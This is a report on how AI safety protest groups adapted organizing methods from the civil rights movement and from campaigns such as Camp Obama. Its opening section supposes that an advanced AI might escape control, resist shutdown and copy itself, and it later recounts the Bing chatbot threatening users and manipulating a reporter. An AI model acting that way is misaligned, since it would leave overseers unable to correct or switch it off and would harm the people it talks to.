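# Organizing methods that AI safety groups took from the civil rights and climate movements

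## What AI safety groups want and why they looked to older movements

Since 2023 a few volunteer groups have campaigned to slow or stop work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Their members fear that these systems could escape human control and, at worst, kill everyone. To find, train and coordinate supporters, the groups have copied methods from older movements, chiefly the American civil rights movement of the 1950s and 1960s and the climate campaigns of this century. Black Americans lived with segregation every day, and climate campaigners could point to floods and pipelines. But the AI groups are small, and their cause rests on a technical argument about machines that nobody has built yet, so the old methods may well not work for them.

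### The case for a pause

Engineers train an AI model on huge amounts of data rather than writing its behavior line by line. They then test it to find out what it will do, but tests can miss things. A weak system can do only limited damage. AI safety groups worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most mental work, and superintelligence, which would outthink them at nearly all of it. If a system like that pursued an aim its makers had not intended, they might be unable to correct it or switch it off. It could copy itself onto other computers. It might also redesign itself, with each version building a more capable one. People would then share the world with a more capable system that did not need them, which some researchers think could end in human extinction.

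Nobody can work out the odds of this from past accidents, so the figures people cite are personal judgments, some of them from people who work at AI companies. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, a campaign page from autumn 2026, quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads the stress-testing of safety methods at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Campaigns choose quotations that suit their purpose, but many people outside them share the worry. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* covered a call by more than 1,000 experts and public figures, including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it.

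A pause is a halt to developing more capable frontier AI until developers meet agreed safety conditions. PauseAI (2024) proposed that training stop on any system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, until people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. A permanent ban would forbid a kind of system regardless of what researchers learn later. The statement that Hinton and Bengio signed is worded as a prohibition but includes conditions for lifting it, so it is in effect a pause on superintelligence alone. If nobody ever found a way to control such systems, however, the pause would last as long as a ban.

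An international treaty can bind countries to either one. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* predicts that no company or country will stop alone, because the first company to build a new AI can make a great deal of money and the first country can gain a great deal of power. It cites as precedents the treaties that banned blinding laser weapons and CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) outlines a possible AI treaty, with an international body to monitor development, a ban on large training runs and limits on research. Scher acknowledges that verification would be hard, because inspectors would have to tell dangerous work from harmless work. Giving up CFCs was also easier than giving up frontier AI would be, because manufacturers could switch to other chemicals, while countries would have no substitute for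 frontier AI.

In its 2024 proposal, PauseAI urged individual countries to act at once without waiting for a treaty, above all the United States (or even California by itself), since nearly all the leading companies are there.

### The inside game and the turn to the public

For years, people who held these views made little effort to win over the public. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (late 2025) describes their approach as an "inside game". Some did safety research at the leading AI companies, while others joined government or think tanks that lobbied for caution. This was a reasonable approach for a technical subject with few decision-makers, and it worked for a while. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI included transparency rules. Britain set up a state institute that hired technical staff from the leading laboratories to test their models. The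 European Union's 2024 AI Act included requirements that safety advocates had championed, and researchers inside the companies secured computing power for work on controlling AI.

Much of this was easy to undo. President Trump rescinded Biden's order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its act. In August 2025 a network of political committees called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry. Critics also feared that companies could use their safety staff as cover while they kept building more powerful models. Felix De Simone, an organizing director at PauseAI US who came from environmental policy, told Transformer that climate campaigning had taught him not to trust an industry or let it set the narrative. He had Exxon in mind. He thought some people in AI safety still sorted AI companies into good guys and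 bad guys.

The first protest groups formed in 2023, before these setbacks and while the inside game was still succeeding, because AI was advancing so quickly. In February of that year, Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine that threatened some of its users. It also spent a long conversation trying to break up a New York Times reporter's marriage, as the neuroscientist and essayist Erik Hoel recounted the following week (Hoel, in *How to navigate the AI apocalypse as a sane person*). In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. PauseAI took its demand from that letter.

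Hoel had by then told AI safety advocates to copy climate activists, in an essay titled *I am Bing, and I am evil* in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. The essay treats AGI as the third threat to the whole species, after nuclear weapons and climate change. Hoel gave humanity "solid Ds" on the first two, a poor but passing grade, and credited collective action for the pass. He conceded that the worst-case stories about AI might be wrong. Early fears that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, or that warming would turn Earth into Venus, were debatable too, and in his view the details did not matter in the end. He also thought containment was feasible, because only a few companies could afford to build the most advanced models. He drew here on George Orwell, who wrote in 1945 that the atom bomb's political effects would depend on whether it was as cheap as a bicycle or as costly as a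 battleship.

Hoel argued that someone who understood the danger of climate change in 1970 could have listed many reasons why the world would never coordinate, but should still have turned to activism without waiting for a complete plan. He summed up that activism as "panic, lobbying, and outrage". For AI, he suggested throwing soup on the doors of OpenAI's offices, in imitation of the climate protesters who had thrown it at a van Gogh painting. He disliked that protest and thought attacks on artworks were probably self-defeating, but he had come to believe that politicians lose the will to act without some public alarm. In a footnote, he ruled out violence because he thought it always backfires.

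Hoel's argument is weakest where it moves from collective action to activism. Collective action on climate includes treaties, subsidies and cheaper solar panels as well as protest, and Hoel offered no way to separate what the protesters achieved from the rest. He recommended a mood and a few tactics, but did not explain how a group gets people to turn up, or to come back the next month. The methods for that came later, from people who had to get others to attend meetings.

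Larger organizations slowly followed the protest groups in appealing to the public. As late as June 2025, a member of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, wrote in Waging Nonviolence (2025) that resistance to AI was scattered and local, whereas the climate movement had turned fragmented concerns into a global call. By February 2026, the Future of Life Institute (2026) was putting six- to seven-figure sums into each of several American states for a campaign on AI regulation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described an eight-week fellowship that required online creators, some of them former climate activists, to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society.

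### Five groups

PauseAI is the oldest of the groups discussed here. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded it in 2023 as a network of local organizations to demand a temporary pause. It forbids its members from breaking the law. PauseAI US, a separate organization led by the former animal welfare activist Holly Elmore, also wants a pause and commits to acting nonviolently and legally.

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter started Stop AI in 2024. They did so because PauseAI's leaders would not let them take illegal direct action, according to PauseAI's account in Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. Stop AI grew out of a "No AGI" hashtag and wants a permanent ban. It practices civil disobedience, which means openly breaking the law as a form of protest. Three of its protesters, including Reichstadter, were arrested in February 2025 after blocking the doors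 of OpenAI's offices.

The other two groups date from 2026, and climate organizers run both. Vael Gates founded Humans in Control that January to seek a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control. Its announcement describes lawful work, such as community presentations and questions to presidential candidates, and takes no position on civil disobedience. Irreplaceable demands "a say" (public control over how companies use AI), "a stake" (an economy that works for everyone) and "a slowdown" (a stop to systems that could threaten human existence). In *Our Plan*, the group aims to win binding federal rules by January 1, 2030, through a broad coalition and the 2028 election. The plan does not include breaking the law.

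So four of the five groups either forbid lawbreaking or leave it out of their published plans, even though they fear human extinction. In *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, Pho (2026) remarked on this gap between the movement's urgency and its willingness to take drastic measures. Pho was reporting on Elliot Callender, 22, who had by then spent ten days on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco.

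### Organizing, mobilizing and four methods

To people who run campaigns, organizing means developing people into leaders who recruit and lead others, so that a group's capacity grows. Humans in Control does this with a "snowflake model", in which a small paid staff finds and coaches volunteers to be leaders, and each of them builds a team of other volunteers. The group measures its success by whether volunteers stay, take on real responsibility and build teams that keep going without close direction from staff. In its announcement, the group said it was too early to tell whether it had succeeded.

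Mobilizing means getting as many people as possible to take a given action, without necessarily developing them further. Irreplaceable's national walkout on October 20, 2026 is an example. People signed up online, and Irreplaceable promised to tell them the nearest site. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) covered one of the gatherings, where protesters wanted a freeze on rapid AI development and more thoughtful regulation from Congress. A crowd can show politicians that people care, but its size doesn't show how many of them will be running meetings months later. One group can both organize and mobilize, as Humans in Control did when it partnered in the walkout.

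The AI groups have drawn on four older methods, which mix the two in different proportions.

- Nonviolent action training prepares people, often by rehearsal, to confront an opponent and stay nonviolent under provocation.
- A ladder of engagement is a planned sequence of requests that leads a newcomer from small acts to large responsibilities.
- Distributed chapters let volunteers in many places start groups and run actions with shared tools and little staff supervision.
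- Momentum-driven mobilization uses mass training and public confrontation to turn bursts of attention into lasting membership.

### How to tell that a group borrowed a method

Some activists name the earlier protests that inspired them. Michael Trazzi, who spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices in 2025, told Transformer that Gandhi's fasts had inspired him. Such statements are better evidence of where activists looked for an example than of what they took from it. On its walkout page, Irreplaceable invokes the rally of June 12, 1982, when a million people filled Central Park in New York to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons, and adds, "They walked out in 1982. Now it's our turn". But the 1982 event was a march and rally held on a Saturday. Irreplaceable took its slogan and founding story from the nuclear freeze movement, but the idea of a weekday walkout must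 have come from somewhere else. A few weeks before the walkout, Lovely (2026) had also looked to the freeze movement for lessons on AI in *Freeze AI!*.

In other cases, an experienced organizer brings habits from earlier work. Jon Warnow, who took over Humans in Control in August 2026, co-founded the climate group 350.org and helped organize the People's Climate March. Phil Aroneanu, Irreplaceable's executive director, also co-founded 350.org, according to Hill Heat's *AI, Climate, and the Future of Work* (2026). An AI safety group could have picked up a method through a career like Warnow's, but the career alone doesn't show that it did. Humans in Control said when it announced his appointment that its core strategy had not changed, so the snowflake model may have been in place before he took charge. But he had already been working closely with the team by then.

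Resemblance is the weakest evidence that a group borrowed a method. Churches, trade unions and chess clubs also have chapters, welcome calls and training weekends, and a new group may come up with them independently because they are the obvious way to organize volunteers. Stop AI's blockade of OpenAI's doors looks like a civil rights sit-in, but the likeness alone doesn't show whether its members learned the tactic from the civil rights movement, from climate groups that had learned it there first, or from no one.

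## Nonviolence workshops and leadership training in the civil rights movement, 1955–1968

Students in Nashville, Tennessee, practiced for months before holding civil rights sit-ins, in which they sat quietly at lunch counters while crowds jeered.

Until the mid-1950s, Black Americans fought segregation mainly in court, through the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP). They won important cases, but white officials in the South resisted the rulings. Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, then won a year-long boycott of the city's segregated buses. In 1957 Martin Luther King Jr. and other ministers formed the Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC) to spread nonviolent direct action, which means confronting an opponent in person, such as through a sit-in or blockade, without using or threatening violence.

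King knew few people who could teach nonviolence. In February 1957 he met James Lawson, a divinity student in Ohio who had gone to prison for defying the Korean War draft and had then worked in India, where he studied Gandhi's methods. Lawson meant to finish his degrees before moving south, but King asked him to come at once. He reached Nashville in January 1958 as a field secretary for the Fellowship of Reconciliation, a Christian pacifist group. *The Making of a Movement* (Cornfield, Coley and colleagues, 2021) lists his reasons for choosing the city: it had four Black colleges and a central location, he could study at Vanderbilt University, his church had its headquarters there, and he expected milder segregation than in Atlanta.

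### Lawson's workshops

Lawson's first workshops drew adults, mostly ministers and churchgoing women, and he began by asking what troubled them. The women talked about shopping downtown. Harvey's department store had a carousel where white children could play while their mothers drank coffee. Black mothers could shop there, but they had to tell their children they couldn't ride. In the Civil Rights Movement Archive's interview *Rev. James Lawson* (1985), Lawson remembered one woman telling the men that they didn't really know what segregation was like, because women did the shopping.

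He taught a campaign as four steps adapted from Gandhi: settle on a problem, negotiate, take direct action, and follow up to make sure the other side keeps its promises. In Nashville he put action before negotiation. He thought a sit-in would be easier to start with than a picket or a boycott, and the downtown lunch counters were a suitable place for one. Clark and Coy (2015), in *Civil Rights, Social Movements, and Domestic Policy*, point out that the stores already sold Black customers other goods, so the owners had trouble explaining why they would not sell them a hamburger.

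The adults decided that college students should hold the sit-ins because working parents could lose their jobs, as Rosa Parks, whose arrest set off the bus boycott, had in Montgomery. From the autumn of 1959, a small group of students met on Tuesday evenings at a Methodist church near Fisk University, a Black college. John Lewis, later a congressman, told an interviewer for the University of Virginia that they debated the world's great religions, studied Gandhi's work in South Africa and India, and spent a lot of time on Henry David Thoreau's case for civil disobedience.

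Many of the students doubted that nonviolence would work. Diane Nash, who became one of the movement's main strategists, said she stayed only because the workshops were "the only game in town". Lawson won over much of the group by starting from the Bible, which most of them had grown up with, rather than from Gandhi, who was a distant figure to a student from Alabama. *Nonviolence as Love in Action* (Howard, 2020) describes how Lawson presented turning the other cheek as a way of resisting.

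The students then rehearsed, with some playing protesters and others playing a white mob that shouted insults, shoved the protesters and sometimes slapped them. They worked through possible responses with Lawson, learning to curl up to protect their vital organs if dragged off a stool, to say nothing when someone shouted in their faces, and to get up and return to their seats. Angeline Butler, who entered Fisk at 15, soon took part in these rehearsals, according to WSLS's *Nashville civil rights veterans see hope for future* (2021).

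In November and December, small teams tried sitting in at real lunch counters. They bought something in the store, sat down at the counter and asked for service. When the staff refused, they talked to the waitress and nearby customers, asked the manager about the store's policy, and left before anyone could arrest them. The teams got practice and learned which stores would be hardest.

Lewis also drew up a page of rules, which the group handed out before its most dangerous sit-in. Protesters were to sit up straight, face the counter, stay polite, never hit or curse back, and report serious incidents to their leader. Lewis ended the page by asking them to remember Jesus, Gandhi and King.

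### The sit-ins of 1960

Four students in Greensboro, North Carolina, sat down at a Woolworth's counter on February 1, 1960, before the students in Lawson's Nashville workshops began their own sit-in campaign. The Greensboro students had nothing like Lawson's months of training, though one of them told Lawson that a comic book on nonviolence from the Fellowship of Reconciliation had influenced him. According to a timeline by the Civil Rights Movement Archive, sit-ins had reached more than thirty communities by the end of February, and more than 70,000 people had joined sit-ins or picket lines by the end of the year. Students could hold a sit-in without long training, so Nashville's workshops mattered more for what they prepared students to endure and for what those students did afterward.

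Their first full sit-in took place on February 13. City leaders treated it as a student prank, and for two weeks the police kept hostile whites away. Lawson spoke to the police chief before the demonstration planned for February 27 and became convinced that this protection would end. Ministers warned the students that morning, but they went ahead with the demonstration.

White youths pulled the students off their stools, beat them and ground out cigarettes on them. Police then arrested 81 protesters, according to the State of Tennessee's *Commemorating Nashville’s African American Community of the 1960s*. As Lewis remembered it, they arrested none of the attackers. Black residents put up about $50,000 in bonds that night, some by mortgaging their houses. But when a judge fined the students $50 each, they refused to pay and went back to jail.

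Marion Barry, a graduate student among them, described the next few days in Southern Exposure's *The Nashville Sit-ins*. On Wednesday, while the first group was still in jail, another group sat in, and police arrested about a hundred more people. By Thursday the authorities had cut the sentences and released people. Arrests deter protests only if a city runs out of protesters before it runs out of jail cells, and Nashville's students kept coming. Later, to avoid arrest, they would walk into a store, wait for it to close its lunch counter, and move on to the next one.

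Meanwhile, Black shoppers boycotted downtown almost completely. On April 19 someone bombed the home of Z. Alexander Looby, the students' chief lawyer, and several thousand people marched to city hall, where the mayor conceded under questioning that the counters should serve everyone. Six stores agreed to do so in May. The merchants feared that white customers would leave, so the organizers arranged for white women to sit at the newly opened counters. Nash told the SNCC Digital Gateway that this made a white boycott impossible.

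Lawson did not think the campaign had persuaded Nashville's white residents. He said that a public vote would have gone against desegregation throughout the campaign, and that opinion changed only after the lunch counters had opened to Black customers and nothing terrible had happened. The stores desegregated their counters because the protests and the boycott were costing them business. Most of the city remained segregated, and the students went on to campaign against segregation in theaters, bus stations and barber shops.

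### What the rehearsals were for

The role-play helped people act while frightened, though it did not take the fear away. Students who had already been slapped during rehearsals in a church basement knew how to respond. Bernard Lafayette, one of the students, called the role-play "emotional conditioning" and said that what happened downtown matched the rehearsal exactly. Lewis, looking back on his first arrest, said twice that he had been afraid.

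Workshop training kept people from hitting back. Movement trainers now call this nonviolent discipline, the ability to stay nonviolent under provocation, fear or despair. Joe Goldthreate, a student whose account Clark and Coy quote, thought he could take anything except being spat on. When a white man spat in his face, he held still because one protester who fought back could get all the others hurt. A single punch would also have let the police and newspapers describe the protest as a brawl.

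Rehearsal probably screened people too. Lawson said that everyone who went out on February 27 had to accept that they would probably face violence and might go to jail. The workshops let anyone who couldn't accept this find out early, and they could do other work for the campaign, such as painting signs or handling donations. Screening got harder after Greensboro, when hundreds of volunteers joined who had missed the autumn sessions. The printed rules and the leader in each store only partly made up for the months of practice they had missed.

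The fourth purpose was to make the opponent's violence visible. If the protesters did nothing but sit, nobody watching could mistake who had started the trouble. Lawson had white sympathizers stand nearby as witnesses in case the students needed them in court. He borrowed the term "moral jiu-jitsu" from the pacifist writer Richard Gregg for the way an attacker loses his balance when the victim neither hits back nor gives in. Lawson once asked a young man who was kicking and cursing at marchers whether his church had taught him to do that, and the man slipped away into the crowd. Nonviolence had a larger effect on people who saw the news that evening than on individual attackers.

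### The workshops as a "movement school"

The fullest research on the workshops comes from a group of sociologists and historians at Vanderbilt. *“Movement Schools” and Dialogical Diffusion of Nonviolent Praxis* (2012), by Isaac, Cornfield and colleagues, uses long interviews with participants to trace how Gandhi's methods reached the American South. They call the workshops a "movement school", a place where people analyze, test and adapt ideas and prepare one another for dangerous protest. In their account, the methods passed through a series of such schools, from India to the Fellowship of Reconciliation and Howard University in Washington, then to Nashville. Nashville graduates then carried the training to places where the movement had not yet taken hold.

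In the Freedom Rides of 1961, Black and white passengers rode together to test a ban on segregation in interstate bus stations. A mob firebombed one bus in Alabama and beat riders on another, and the Congress of Racial Equality, which had organized the trip, called it off. Diane Nash and other Nashville students thought that stopping would teach segregationists that violence worked, so they sent ten riders to Birmingham. The police chief jailed them and had them driven back to the Tennessee state line. Nash sent a car to pick them up and sent a second group of riders by train. In *How Movements (Sometimes) Move*, Isaac, Cornfield and Dickerson (2024) count 43 people from the Nashville movement among the 436 who rode that year. They also found that Nashville activists took part in the campaigns in Birmingham in 1963 and Selma in 1965, and in the Memphis sanitation strike of 1968.

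It's harder to say how much of this the training caused. *Preparation Pathways and Movement Participation* (Isaac, Coley and colleagues, 2016) found that people who had attended the workshops took part in protests more intensely and for longer. But so did people who had protested before they came to Nashville, and the two groups overlapped. Cornfield and colleagues compared 24 student participants, and all five core leaders in the sample were Black students from outside Nashville with earlier protest experience. Lawson may have made them leaders, or attracted people who would have led anyway. The researchers also chose Nashville because it was exceptional, and relied on people's memories decades after the events. Lawson co-wrote the 2012 paper, which makes it more detailed but less independent.

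In 1958 and 1959 he also ran short workshops across the South and beyond. About a dozen of the places he visited had sit-ins before mid-April 1960, and at least as many did not. This is only a rough check on whether the workshops led to sit-ins, because he tended to visit college towns, which were likely to have sit-ins with or without him.

### Ella Baker and the search for local leaders

Lawson trained a small, close group to a high standard. Ella Baker, who was running SCLC's office in 1960, cared more about how many people could lead. In the 1940s she had traveled the South for the NAACP, helping branch members take up problems in their own towns. She thought SCLC depended too much on King. A movement built around one famous man could stall if he made a mistake or died, and everyone else in it learned to wait for him.

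That April, Baker invited student protesters to a conference in Raleigh, North Carolina. Between 100 and 200 came from 56 colleges and high schools. She advised them not to become the youth wing of SCLC or any other organization, and they founded the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC). Nashville sent 16 people, while most schools sent one or two, and Lawson drafted the statement of purpose. SNCC therefore began with Nashville's philosophy of nonviolence and Baker's idea of "group-centered" leadership.

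SNCC's field secretaries, many of them former students living on a few dollars a week, moved to rural counties in Mississippi, Georgia and Alabama and stayed with local families. They went door to door asking people to try to register to vote, though sharecroppers who did so could lose their homes or their lives. They looked for people whose neighbors already trusted them and encouraged them to run the meetings. Training included long discussions, because people who had reached a decision through argument could explain it to others. Fannie Lou Hamer, a plantation worker from Ruleville, Mississippi, first tried to register in 1962. She became a SNCC field secretary, held one of Lawson's workshops in her home, and in 1964 challenged her state's all-white delegation at the Democratic convention.

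This is organizing in the strict sense, and later movements turned it into courses and manuals. The evidence that it worked comes mostly from cases like Hamer's, since nobody compared the counties that SNCC organized this way with similar ones that it didn't. It was slow, and it registered few voters in Mississippi in its first years. SNCC also didn't keep everything that Lawson had taught. According to the SNCC Digital Gateway's *Nashville Student Movement*, few SNCC members were as committed to nonviolence as the Nashville group. In 1966 SNCC replaced Lewis as chairman with Stokely Carmichael, who had treated nonviolence as a tactic and soon made "Black Power" SNCC's slogan.

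### Who went to Mississippi

In 1964 SNCC and its allies tried a faster approach, inviting hundreds of college students, most of them white northerners, to spend the summer in Mississippi registering voters and teaching in "freedom schools". Some SNCC staff feared that confident outsiders would push aside the local people the staff had spent years encouraging. The project was also dangerous, and in late June the Ku Klux Klan murdered three of its workers.

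The sociologist Doug McAdam found the original applications for Freedom Summer in an archive at the King Center in Atlanta. In a 1986 paper, he used them to compare 720 people who took part with 241 who were accepted but never arrived, a quarter of the total.

The applicants who went and those who backed out did not differ much in what they believed. Those who went belonged to more organizations, had done more civil rights work, and had more and closer ties to other people who were going. McAdam traced these ties through the application forms, which asked applicants to name people who should receive news of their summer. He concluded that shared values made people willing to go, while experience and friends led them to go.

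His finding is easy to overstate because everyone in the comparison had already filled in a long application to spend a summer in the most dangerous state in the South. Nearly all of them were strongly convinced, so conviction could not explain much of the difference between them, though it may well explain why these students applied and millions of others did not. Friendships were also not assigned at random. Committed activists make activist friends, so the ties may partly measure commitment that the forms missed. Still, organizers can use the finding that, among people who have said yes, those with a friend in the group are likelier to come. A group that recruits strangers through an argument on the internet starts with few such friendships and has to create them.

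### Did protest move voters?

Lawson wanted the nation to see who was being violent. *Agenda Seeding* (Wasow 2020) is the best-known attempt to find out whether that changed votes. Wasow matched records of Black-led protests from 1960 to 1972 with news coverage, speeches in Congress, opinion polls and county election results. Nonviolent protests, especially those attacked by police or white vigilantes, drew more coverage and focused it on civil rights. Violence by protesters also drew coverage, but shifted its focus to crime and order.

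Democratic presidential candidates won a vote share 1.6 to 2.5% higher in counties near nonviolent protests, according to PoliSciData's account of Wasow's paper. Wasow estimated that the violent protests of 1968 moved white voters toward the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9%, probably enough to give Richard Nixon the presidency.

Activists choose where to protest, which leaves the result for nonviolent protest open to doubt. Lawson picked Nashville partly because he expected less resistance there. If others chose locations the same way, counties near protests might already have been moving toward the Democrats. Wasow compared counties over time and adjusted for many differences between them, which reduces this problem but can't remove it.

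Wasow had a better method for 1968, which used rainfall to estimate how riots affected votes. Riots broke out in more than a hundred cities after King's assassination that April, but fewer people riot in the rain, so Wasow compared places where the weather had discouraged violence with places where it had not. This assumes that April rain affected November's votes only through the riots. Rainfall varies by region, and regional politics were also shifting in 1968, so critics can fairly ask whether those shifts explain some of the effect. The range of the estimated effect is also wide. Even so, the evidence that violence hurt the cause in 1968 is stronger than the evidence that nonviolence helped it at the polls.

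The political scientist Ryan Enos, quoted by Daniela Blei, also cautioned that the numbers may not apply to protests today, even ones about race, because racial attitudes have changed since the 1960s and the riots of that decade were far more destructive than recent ones.

### What the methods depended on

Lawson and Baker worked within an existing community. Black churches gave the Nashville movement meeting rooms, money and a way to reach thousands of people on a Sunday morning. Kelly Miller Smith, the pastor of First Baptist Church, called the protesters "the children" in his sermons, and after the arrests the adults rallied to them as if they were family. Black lawyers defended them, and teachers and students from Meharry Medical College treated their injuries. The colleges brought together young people with free time and few dependents, who then recruited one another. Lewis alone had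 recruited 9 of the 24 students in Cornfield and colleagues' comparison. But the NAACP's national office told its student chapters to stay out of the sit-ins, and Tennessee A&I, a public college, expelled 14 students for joining the Freedom Rides.

Black mothers in Nashville knew from daily life that segregation harmed them. Lawson's meetings helped people learn from one another which part of it to attack first. Training could then concentrate on courage and discipline, with little time spent proving that there was a problem.

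Students who sat at a whites-only lunch counter disrupted the segregation they opposed and showed what life without it would look like. The stores also depended on Black customers, who could shop elsewhere. A manager could meet the students' immediate demand by serving them, but when Stop AI's members block an office door, letting them in would not give them the permanent ban on superintelligence they want.

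## Volunteer ladders, leadership teams and distributed chapters, 1965–2016

Marshall Ganz left Harvard a year before graduating to join Freedom Summer in Mississippi, where he worked with SNCC, the student group that Ella Baker had helped to found. Police there arrested him twice, according to Harvard Gazette's *How Marshall Ganz found his calling as activist, scholar, mentor* (2023). By the autumn of 1965 he was back in his home state of California, where Cesar Chavez was trying to unionize farm workers. Ganz spent 16 years with Chavez's union, the United Farm Workers, and became its director of organizing. He later returned to Harvard and taught a course on organizing, and his students used its methods in presidential campaigns.

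### From boycott committees to Camp Obama

The union asked shoppers to boycott grapes and sent Ganz to run the campaign in Toronto, where he had to keep Canadians campaigning for farm laborers they had never met. Eventually there were separate committees for suburbs such as Scarborough and North York and for other cities such as Ottawa. In *Q&A*, an interview with the magazine Maclean's, he recalled that one energetic person often started a local boycott, but that it didn't last long or spread far unless a committee formed. He had no theory at the time of why committees made this difference.

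Decades later, Ganz and Ruth Wageman, a social psychologist who studied teams, worked out a way to train volunteer leaders. They tried it at the Sierra Club, an American environmental group with about 750,000 members and some 12,500 volunteer leadership posts to fill. *Organizing Obama* (Ganz, 2009) describes two ways volunteer groups fail. In some, one person does all the work and complains that nobody helps. Others distrust leadership so much that they refuse any structure and become chaotic. Ganz and Wageman trained whole teams together and had each team agree on a purpose, a set of rules and a distinct job for every member.

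Barack Obama's first presidential campaign then let Ganz try this on a larger scale. By July 2007 thousands of people had offered to help, and the campaign had little for most of them to do. Buffy Wicks, who ran its work in the western states and had learned Ganz's methods in an earlier campaign, held two training sessions in California with his help. At these two-and-a-half-day "Camp Obamas", volunteers formed teams and left with goals to meet, whereas an ordinary training just taught them how to mark a voter list. The campaign also gave the teams access to its voter file, which campaigns usually guard. In two weeks Wicks had 200 teams and four organizers to coordinate them. Most of the teams lasted until election day, although their coaching was patchy.

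### The story of self, us and now

Volunteers arrived at the first of these sessions expecting to learn to tell Obama's story. The trainers told them to learn to tell their own instead, since people could watch Obama on television. The method, which Ganz calls "public narrative", has three parts. A story of self explains what in the speaker's life led them to the cause. A story of us recalls something the listeners have been through together. A story of now sets out the challenge and the choice they face, with some reason to hope that their choice will work.

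Suppose a woman is trying to save her town's hospital. She describes the night her father had a heart attack and the ambulance got him there in nine minutes. She asks who else in the room was born or treated there, and most hands go up. Then she says the county votes in three weeks, two commissioners are undecided, and she needs everyone to bring three neighbors to Tuesday's hearing. Ganz thinks listeners put themselves in the main character's place and so feel what is at stake, which they rarely do when given a list of policies. In his worksheet *What Is Public Narrative*, he stresses that the aim is to get others to act, not to express oneself.

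Some experimental evidence supports this. Magee (2020), in *Experiments in Advocacy*, reports a study in which the political scientist Hahrie Han had four assistants stop 166 pedestrians and ask for donations to an environmental group. All the pedestrians heard facts about water pollution, and some also heard the assistant describe growing up near a lake that was now endangered. Of those who heard the story, 68% gave money, compared with 49% of the rest. But the assistants had memorized the story from a template with a blank for their home state, so it seems to have worked without the soul-searching that Ganz's trainers ask for. Giving money to a stranger on the street is also a much smaller commitment than joining a campaign.

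Magee also describes two experiments relevant to the story of now. Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline emailed about 101,000 people on behalf of a climate group, and some of the emails included a paragraph on how warming threatened the reader's food or health. The added paragraphs made readers more worried about climate change but cut the number who signed a petition by 15% and 13%. Levine and Kline think people who feel threatened become less generous with their time and money. This is awkward for AI safety groups, which warn about human extinction.

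### The snowflake model

Each member of a Camp Obama team was supposed to go home and build their own team. On a diagram, the branching teams look like a snowflake. Instead of a wheel's single hub, a snowflake has "a bunch of different hubs", as Jeremy Bird, who directed Obama's field staff in South Carolina, told the Christian Science Monitor in *From college classroom to Obama's campaign*. Humans in Control later adopted this model.

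Ohio in 2008 supplies most of the numbers for a worked example. Ryan Clay, a paid organizer in the southwest of the state, had six teams. A typical team had a leader and four coordinators, who might look after canvassing, phone calls, recruitment and data. Suppose that each coordinator also looks after five other volunteers. Then:

- 1 organizer supports 6 team leaders
- 6 leaders support 6 × 4 = 24 coordinators
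- 24 coordinators support 24 × 5 = 120 volunteers

That makes 150 people. If each of them needs half an hour of conversation a week, an organizer working alone would need 75 hours a week. With the snowflake, Clay would spend three hours with his six leaders, each leader would spend two hours with their coordinators, and each coordinator would spend two and a half hours with their volunteers. The leaders are the weak point, because if one quits, the organizer loses touch with 24 people at once. But the coordinators know one another, and one of them may be able to take over.

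According to OUPblog, Obama's 2012 campaign had 2.2 million volunteers in 10,000 neighborhood teams, and 30,000 leaders and core members who gave more than ten hours a week. That is three leaders or core members per team, and about 73 volunteers for each leader or core member. Nobody can get to know and train 73 people in ten hours a week, so the campaign probably organized a much smaller number of people, who mobilized most of the 2.2 million for particular tasks.

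Ganz credits this kind of organizing with Obama's success in the South Carolina primary. By October 2007 Bird's staff there had held about 400 house meetings, attended by some 4,000 people, and on the day of the vote the campaign had 15,000 volunteers. Obama lost New Hampshire, where paid staff spent months phoning and canvassing the same voters. But he might have won South Carolina with an ordinary campaign, because more than half of its Democratic primary voters were Black, and they strongly favored him. Ganz is also not a neutral judge, because he had trained Bird.

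### The ladder of engagement

An organizer still has to find the six leaders, and a ladder of engagement is one way to do it. Zack Exley, a veteran of online campaigning, watched Clay use one and described it in HuffPost's *The New Organizers, Part 1*, a month before the 2008 election. Before she retired, Glenna Fisher had managed the shipping of millions of pounds of steel a year, yet earlier campaigns had only asked her to phone voters and read from a script. Clay saw her name on the Obama website and invited her to a coffee shop. He asked her to help find other volunteers, and she came back with names from a church service. He then gave her harder and harder tasks, and she did not know that he was testing her. They had another one-to-one meeting, a private conversation in which an organizer learns a volunteer's motives and agrees on a next step. There he went through a team leader's duties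 and gave her a binder that listed them before letting her accept the job.

Jackie Bray, a field director in Ohio, told Exley the order in which her staff made requests. The sample ladder here uses that order and invented numbers for a group that starts with 1,000 sign-ups.

| Rung | What the person has done | Request that moves them up | People who get this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter | Signed up online | Meet an organizer for coffee | 1,000 |
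| Prospect | Had a one-to-one meeting | Invite friends to a meeting at your house | 200 |
| Host | Held the meeting | Run Saturday's canvass and train the newcomers | 80 |
| Trainer | Trained other volunteers | Take charge of canvassing in your neighborhood | 40 |
| Coordinator | Held a lasting job | Lead the whole team | 20 |
| Team leader | Built and coached a team | Help a coordinator start another team | 5 |

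Organizers also use each request to learn whether a volunteer has an ability the next job needs. A house meeting shows whether people come when the host invites them. Running a canvass shows whether a volunteer can teach, which Bray cared about more than how many doors the volunteer knocked on. She said her organizers coached people who failed a step instead of dropping them.

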